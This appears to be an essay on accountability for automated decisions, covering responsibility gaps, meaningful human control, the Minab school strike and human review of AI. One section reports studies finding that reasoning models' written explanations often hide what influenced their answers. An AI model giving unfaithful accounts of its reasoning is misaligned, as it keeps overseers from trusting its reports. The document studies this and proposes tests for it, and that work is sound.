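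The evidence on what people prefer is mixed. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", the tendency to see human judges as fairer than AI ones.

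Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) found such a gap in two experiments. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. This suggests that people value human judges partly for the chance to speak and to understand the result, which a machine could also offer.

Other experiments suggest that the type of decision matters. Min Kyung Lee (2018) found that people considered algorithms about as fair as human managers at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. In a survey experiment by Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020), 958 people in the Netherlands often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. These studies used imagined decisions and predate the AI systems people now use every day, so they are weak evidence of opinion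 in 2026.

Some people have good reason to prefer a machine. Susienka acknowledges that people who have faced biased courts may want an AI judge, and she does not want to rule this out. She also cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and she suspects this partly reflects distrust of each other and of institutions. If we owe recognition to the person a decision concerns, it seems that person can give it up in return for fewer errors, which supports letting people choose between a human and a machine.

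One defendant's choice to be judged by a machine can affect whether others can have a human judge. If 95% of defendants chose the machine, a court might stop training and paying enough judges for the other 5%. Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society where humans still make enough of the important decisions.

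## Who answers for a machine's errors, and does accountability cost accuracy?

Suppose an automated system wrongly stops a claimant's payments, and she falls behind with her rent. She may want somebody to blame, an explanation, and compensation. People use the word "responsibility" for all three, but each has different conditions. Blame usually requires a fault, such as carelessness or malice. Answerability, the duty to explain, and liability, the duty to pay for the damage, can both fall on people who took every care. The office using the system might therefore owe her an explanation and compensation even if nobody there deserves blame.

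A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether machines create such gaps, partly because they mean different things by responsibility.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) ties responsibility for an accident to whoever had control. If someone burns a candle in the normal way and the house catches fire, that person is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings,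 and a person could not supervise a large group of lifts in real time.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whether the machine itself could be responsible. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers for choices the aircraft learned to make, just as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their adult children do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. We could lock the aircraft up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless it could suffer.

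Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The maker of a learning system cannot foresee what it will do in a particular case.
3. The user cannot control it in that case, because it works too fast or has information the user lacks.
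4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine, because it cannot suffer and so cannot undergo punishment.
5. So when the system does harm, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use them, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

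Premise 2 is true of many systems, but an office can often foresee how many errors its system will make without knowing who will suffer them. If the system is wrong 4% of the time, the office can expect about 4,000 errors in 100,000 claims. Matthias objects that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But the office chose to accept those errors, and it can answer for that choice. In another of his examples, the designers of a lung cancer detector likewise chose to risk false alarms rather than missed cancers. Matthias thinks they did their best and are not to blame for a false alarm. That seems right, but a patient who suffers one can still ask them to defend their choice.

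### Denying the gap

Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a machine's independence does not excuse everyone around it. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out what could go wrong. She cannot predict its movements, but she is plainly to blame if it injures someone. Responsibility gaps, in which no one is to blame for a harm, must therefore be limited to harms that happen even though everyone took proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when this happens. He also doubts that the gaps would make people careless, since careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment.

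Many failures of automated decisions involve carelessness. An office that launches a system without checking a sample of its decisions is careless, even if nobody could have predicted a particular mistake.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. He may be right about the word "gap". But Königs could instead say that nobody is to blame for some harms, which is also true of many accidents that don't involve machines.

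Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to tell the parents that their child's death was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The answer may be short, for example that the driver took every precaution and could not have stopped in time.

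When an autonomous lorry hits someone, this condition may apply to its engineers, testers, safety consultants and user, as well as the officials who set the safety standards. Kiener admits that this creates a new problem, because nobody can hold all of them to account and choosing a few would be arbitrary. A claimant who has lost her payments faces a similar practical problem, because a dozen people telling her they did their best will not restore them. She needs one person or office that must reply to her and has the authority to correct the decision.

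*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The names suggest a useful distinction between not knowing who is responsible and giving control to the wrong people. Better records could fix the first problem but not the second. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) connects the dispute over these gaps to an old one about how much attitudes such as resentment should matter in our thinking about responsibility. That would explain why better technology has not settled the dispute.

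### Agreeing to answer or pay

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to make someone answerable in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a high-ranking person would publicly accept responsibility for whatever an army's robots did, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They acknowledge that this resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent makes it fair. In *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people could take responsibility for a harm simply by declaring that they do.

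If the robots commit an atrocity that the general could not have prevented, such a promise does not make her deserve punishment for murder. But she can promise to investigate, explain and resign, as some government ministers resign over mistakes they knew nothing about. A benefits office could likewise name the official who must answer for its system.

Compensation is easier to arrange, because the law already makes people pay for some harms without proof of fault, which is called strict liability. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, and can reduce the risk or insure against it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products. Manufacturers must pay for injuries and property damage caused by defects, even if they were not careless. But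 the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a stopped benefit, and a system that makes some errors is not necessarily defective. An office would need a broader rule to compensate every claimant whose payments it wrongly stops.

### Gaps worth having

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it may sometimes be better if nobody has to bear responsibility for a choice. He means choices where every option violates some moral duty, as when a doctor can save only one of two dying patients. People who make such choices may feel guilty whatever they do, and others may blame them unfairly. Asking someone else to choose just passes the burden on. If a machine chooses, nobody has to carry it, provided we don't then look for someone to blame.

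Danaher limits this to tragic choices and reliable systems, and considers several objections:

- Drawing lots would also spare people the choice. He agrees that this is sometimes best, but a hospital dividing its budget among many treatments would want to weigh the reasons for each.
- The managers who handed over the choice remain responsible for the result. Danaher replies that they answer for the decision to delegate, which can be blameless even if the result is terrible. Two farmers who send a dispute to an arbitrator are not responsible for the ruling.
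- Companies may use machines to hide their own role in a harm. He wants an open discussion before anyone delegates a choice, about whether it is really tragic.
- Programming a machine forces people to spell out how they trade one patient's interests against another's, which makes the choice harder to bear. Danaher replies that designers can leave the trade-off vague, and that explanations are not always good.

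The last reply gives up too much accountability. A hospital can spare its doctors blame and still tell a family what rule it used and why. Most automated decisions are also not tragic. For example, a claimant either meets the conditions for a benefit or does not, and an office that gets this wrong has made an ordinary mistake.

### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people usually find someone to blame. The phrase "moral crumple zones", which Susienka quotes, comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, its nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

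One of her cases is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The system relied on the driver to brake but was not designed to alert her when she needed to. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

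The driver was partly to blame, since the investigators concluded she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety planning and its supervision of its drivers. People find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber could have planned for this far more easily than she could have overcome it.

Rules can make this kind of blame almost automatic. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under that rule only the pilot can be at fault if a crash follows. Similarly, if a benefits office's software contract says that the officer always makes the final decision, every error counts as hers, even if she had two minutes per case and no access to the claimant's file.

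Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses. The operators could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish thinks operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a sudden, highly publicised accident.

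*Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) makes a similar argument about social media moderators. Software decides which posts they see, and company rules decide how they must label them, so they take on responsibility without power. Clyde thinks the executives and engineers who run the system and design the review should be accountable instead. They should be accountable for the design, but a moderator who approves posts without reading them is still at fault, because blame should depend on what each person could have done differently.

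### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

Whoever has to answer for a decision needs to know how the system reached it. This may be impossible with an opaque model, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. If opaque models are more accurate, an office has to choose between making fewer errors and being able to explain them.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because of how patients respond to them. Plausible explanations can also mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives, until a trial in the late 1980s found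 that patients who took them were more likely to die.

London's argument depends on good tests, and a test on past records may not be good enough. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a readable list of rules, included a rule that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. The researchers feared that their neural network, which was more accurate but not readable, had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it on patients. A randomised trial might have exposed the problem, but only after a patient had been harmed.

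The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) questions whether the choice is necessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that interpretable models usually match opaque ones on tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful facts such as age, income and previous convictions. Her example predicts a new arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
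- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk score. Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also distrusts explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one, because if the two disagree in 10% of cases, the explanation is wrong in those cases.

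The pneumonia research supports Rudin's claim. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported an interpretable model that predicted deaths about as well as the opaque models they compared it with, and let doctors find and remove the asthma rule. But the claim is a generalisation, so an office should build both kinds of model and compare them on its own cases. The claim also doesn't extend to images or long documents, where large neural networks do much better than any model simple enough for a person to read.

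### Explanations from language models

A language model can read a claimant's letters and medical notes and, unlike older opaque systems, explain its decision in plain English. But the explanation may not describe how it reached the decision.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Models were given multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the rough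 size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

Those models are long out of date, and current ones may do better or worse. But an office should not assume that an explanation is faithful just because it is sensible. It can test the explanation by changing details in the claim. If the stated reason for a refusal is a missing payslip, adding the payslip should change the decision. If changing the claimant's name also changes the decision, the explanation is incomplete.

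Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful to a claimant. If the model's stated reason for a refusal is a missing payslip and she has proof that she sent it, she can challenge the refusal. The office could also require a separate check that the stated reason is true and sufficient under the rules. This would prevent refusals based on invented reasons, but a system might still refuse foreign claimants over missing payslips while overlooking the same fault in others, and each refusal would look correct on its own.

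### When the less accurate system leaves fewer errors

Explanations can also reduce errors by helping people notice and appeal wrong decisions. Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions and can use either of two models. The opaque model is wrong in 4% of cases, and appeals correct only 5% of its errors because few people can tell what went wrong, which leaves 3,800 errors. The interpretable model is wrong in 5% of cases, but appeals correct 30% of its errors, which leaves 3,500.

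| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at first | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors that appeals repair | 200 | 1,500 |
| Errors that remain | 3,800 | 3,500 |

The interpretable model makes 1,000 more errors but leaves 300 fewer. In general, if a model has an error rate *e* and appeals repair a share *r* of its errors, the share of decisions that stay wrong is

*e* × (1 − *r*).

These figures are invented, and fairly small changes would reverse the result. The opaque model would leave fewer errors if appeals repaired less than 24% of the interpretable model's errors or more than 12.5% of the opaque model's, or if the interpretable model's error rate were above about 5.4%. The 30% repair rate may be optimistic, since insurers in the Medicare audit had reversed only about a quarter of their wrong refusals after three months. But if Rudin is right and the interpretable model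 is also wrong in only 4% of cases, it would leave only 2,800 errors.

The example also assumes that every error is a wrong refusal. Suppose instead that half of each model's errors are payments to people who don't qualify, and nobody appeals against those. The opaque model then leaves 1,900 wrong refusals and 2,000 wrong payments, or 3,900 errors. The interpretable model leaves 1,750 wrong refusals and 2,500 wrong payments, or 4,250 errors. The opaque model now leaves fewer errors, but the interpretable one still does less harm if a wrong refusal is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrong payment.

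Delay matters too, because an appeal may succeed only after the claimant has lost her home. With the original figures, the opaque model does less harm overall if a repaired error does more than about 23% as much harm as an unrepaired one. This is a good reason to put accuracy first in much of medicine, as London recommends, because a successful appeal a year later does little for someone whose cancer a system missed. A claimant who gets her money back within a week has lost much less.

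Liability can give the office a reason to choose the worse system. If it pays £600 for each error that an appeal proves, the opaque model costs it £120,000 and the interpretable one £900,000, even though the interpretable one leaves fewer people with a wrong decision. A regulator could correct this by also charging the office for unrepaired errors, estimated from a random sample of its decisions. The interpretable model would be cheaper only if this charge exceeded £2,600 per unrepaired error.

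## What makes human control meaningful?

An office can make an official accountable for its system without giving her real control over it. She may have only two minutes for each case, or not know how old the system's data is. Real control is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

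### Where the phrase came from

In 2013, the British government promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns to limit the harm weapons do, thought this promised very little. Somebody always sets the terms of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in some sense. Article 36's *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) pointed to a 2011 Ministry of Defence document. According to that document, letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only "a small technical step" and could be legal.

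The group called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. This has at least three requirements:

- The operator and planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects, and why anyone or anything suggested this target.
- A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the result.

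One attack may include several targets, but on this view human control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need separate thought. A later briefing by Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

People who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" often left out "over individual attacks", according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Without those words, the phrase can mean much less. For example, a general who can recall a fleet of drones controls the fleet, even if she never learns what any of them attacked.

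### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into a philosophical theory. They started from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for their actions only if they have "guidance control" over them. This means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own.

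Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees a stranger collapse in the street may recognise a strong reason to go out and help, but be unable to respond to it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons well enough, but the process by which he does so is not really his own.

On this account, the process can include a machine. If you toss a coin to decide something, you are responsible for the result because you chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore adapted both parts of guidance control to systems of people and machines.

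Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They borrow the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that knowledge takes more than being right. Suppose a drone's software reports whether there are children at a target. It tracks that fact if two things are true:

- If there were children at the target, the software would report them.
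- If there were no children, it would not report any.

The report must then affect the attack. A system can also give correct answers for a while without tracking anything that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. No system is perfectly reliable, so somebody has to judge how reliable it must be for its purpose.

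The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, responsibility for a machine's action may trace back to a choice someone made long before.

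The same person must understand both a system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case nobody meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is a responsibility gap.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty partly because of that control.

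### A car that hands back control

In 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, failed to recognise a white lorry crossing the road. Autopilot could steer and brake, but the driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

A similar car might sound an alarm two seconds before a collision and return control when the driver presses a button. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 63 metres in two seconds, but the typical stopping distance in Britain's Highway Code is 96 metres. A driver who pressed the button immediately would formally be in control but would still hit the lorry.

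This arrangement fails the tracking condition, because everybody involved wants the car to stop for lorries and neither the car nor the driver can make it stop in time. It may well fail the tracing condition too. The engineers know the car's limits, but the terms of sale make the driver responsible. The driver accepted those terms but overestimates how well the car drives.

A driverless shuttle could meet both conditions. It might run slowly along a lane closed to other traffic and stop whenever its sensors disagree, while the town's transport manager has studied its test results, can suspend the service, and accepts that she must answer for accidents. With no driver, the shuttle responds to the reasons of the people who planned the service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes to keep a vehicle under control even if it cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, an office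 that automates a clear age rule and checks the results may have more control over its decisions than one whose officers click "confirm" on fraud scores they cannot examine.

A machine can sometimes give a person more control by overruling them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a proposal by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to rank reasons by how closely they bear on what a car does. A driver's intention to turn right is close, her plan to get home safely is more remote, and traffic law may be more remote still. The car follows the closest reason that does not conflict with a more remote one. If the driver takes the wheel and fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes control back because she also wants to get home alive.

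Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered this rule only as a simple example, and it is too simple. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital may have a good reason to break the speed limit, but under this rule the car will always obey the limit if the law counts as the more remote reason.

### Which reasons, and what if they run out?

Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Much of the earlier work on tracking had focused on people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons instead. A drug addict acts on her own desires, but she lacks control because she cannot respond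 to the good reasons for stopping.

Kozlovski objects that a system that tracked only normative reasons might be too paternalistic. Suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but perhaps the car should still obey. Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for people's choices is itself a normative reason. That seems right, but the designers would then have to decide how to weigh that respect against the child's interests.

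The unlawful attack is a harder case for Veluwenkamp's reading. The weapon responds to the commander's motives but not to the good reasons against attacking, so it fails to track normative reasons. The weapon would therefore be outside meaningful human control, even though the commander is plainly responsible for the attack.

Veluwenkamp has a solution, though it comes from a different argument. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a car should brake to save a life, the driver, the engineer and the regulator all have the same reason to want it to brake, so we can't tell from the car's response to that reason which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons. This also solves the problem of the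 unlawful attack, because tracing leads to the commander whatever her reasons were.

Kozlovski's main criticism is that reasons often don't settle what a system should do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they are not exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the matter, and for most people it wouldn't.

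A system might recommend giving a donated organ to one patient because she is younger, even though another patient has waited longer. Her age is a reason to choose her, but it doesn't explain why age should outweigh waiting time. A doctor who has to justify the recommendation needs to know how the system made that trade-off. Software can always produce a score, but its designers may have made up the scale it uses to compare age with waiting time.

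The system could make no recommendation in such cases, though Kozlovski warns that this could make it nearly useless if they are common. Alternatively, a hospital could openly adopt a rule for them, such as favouring whoever has waited longest, and take responsibility for that choice. Tracking is still useful, because a system can rule out bad options even if reasons don't determine which of the good ones to choose.

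Others complain that the idea is too vague to turn into law or engineering. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews these complaints and several attempts to make the idea more precise. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, for example, propose rules that set the kind of human control a weapon needs according to its mission, where it operates and how it works. Under such rules, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea might need only supervision, while a weapon searching for fighters in a city might need a person to approve every attack.

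A vague legal standard can still work if courts apply it often enough to clarify it. People have a fair idea of what "reasonable care" requires, for example, because courts have applied it to so many accidents. But courts seldom hear cases about military targeting, and armies keep much of the evidence secret, so a vague rule about weapons would probably stay vague for much longer.

### Who must approve an attack?

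The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". Nor does it require a person to approve each attack, though senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before the military develops or uses them.

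At the end of 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force. In 2023, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks, but Russia was among the three countries opposed.

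Scholars also disagree about when a person must decide. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro thinks someone must approve each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks careful planning beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person at the last step, but they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to plan their use. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would have to consider, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

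### Targets by the hundred

None of these rules would do much about software that recommends targets and leaves people to order the strikes. The United States used such a system, Palantir's Maven, in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

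US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day's rate averages about one target every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), says operators have very little time to review each target, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

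A large military could carefully review 1,000 targets in a day. If an analyst spent 20 minutes on each target, the work would take 333 hours, or about 42 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. But a commander who personally approved all 1,000 would have less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleeping, and would have to rely almost entirely on the conclusions of the analysts and the software.

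### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that American forces were likely responsible.

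The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reports an analysis by Amnesty International which found that the building was once inside the base, until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026, the school had its own website. The accounts of the strike largely agree that the Americans were using old information, but they differ about why nobody corrected it:

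- An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account, in which the warnings appeared in the targeting software itself.

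AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly listed reliance on Maven as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates that reported finding. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

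The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but human approval would not have been enough to meet the tracking condition. The Americans would have struck the building if it had still belonged to the navy, and they struck it even though it was a school, so in this case the system of people and software did not respond to the fact that mattered most. The reasons also settled what to do here, since nobody defends bombing a primary school by mistake.

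The person who approved the strike would probably have made the same decision after another hour reading the same file. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old satellite pictures with new ones.

When there are hundreds of targets, people therefore have to exercise much of their control earlier, by setting the rules for what gets onto the list. A military could have its software withhold any fixed target until someone has checked a recent picture of it. If CNN's sources are right, a warning that officers can dismiss is not enough. The delay would be a drawback, especially in a surprise attack, but a building would still be there after the check.

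One terrible mistake among 13,000 targets is not enough evidence to judge how often the system was wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot say whether AI is making its operations better or worse if it does not assess their effects.

Whether anyone met the tracing condition depends on facts that the Pentagon has not made public. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded its findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. If an official read a warning about old intelligence and went ahead to save time, responsibility traces to that official. If the people who approved the strike trusted the database, and those who knew its faults had no say in the attack, then knowledge and responsibility were split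 between the two groups, much as they were between the car's engineers and its driver.

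## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Organisations often ask a person to check a machine's decisions, hoping to correct its mistakes. As with appeals, this reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than she creates.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions and spoils a share *w* of its right ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is

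*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*,

which is lower than *e* only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If a machine decides 10,000 claims and gets 4% of them wrong, it makes 400 errors. A reviewer who corrects 30% of those errors but wrongly changes 3% of the right decisions removes 120 errors and adds 288, which raises the total to 568. To break even, she could wrongly change only 1.25% of the right decisions, or one in 80. This limit gets stricter as the machine gets more accurate, and would be about one in 330 if the machine were wrong on only 1% of claims.

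When the decision is yes or no, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. In this example, 120 of 408 overrides (29%) are right, so review makes the decisions worse. An office that took frequent overrides as a sign of careful review would miss this.

Review is much easier if the machine flags cases readily and people check only the flagged ones. In the earlier benefits example, 4,900 of the 6,700 flagged claims were honest and 1,800 were fraudulent. A reviewer who corrected 30% of the false flags would spare 1,470 honest claimants. She could then wrongly clear about 80% of the flagged frauds and still remove more errors than she added.

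### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

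People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The results for hotel reviews and birds come from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues use them to illustrate the pattern, and suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Margondai and colleagues report the diagnosis scores, which come from a 2024 trial in which physicians used GPT-4.

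Most of the pooled experiments tested simpler systems than today's. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

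The pattern has persisted through a large change in technology, though peer-reviewed experiments do not yet cover the newest models. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average does not reliably predict what would happen in a particular office.

People do sometimes improve on the machine's results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. The paper attributes this to skill in getting information from the AI, checking for errors and knowing when to rely on it.

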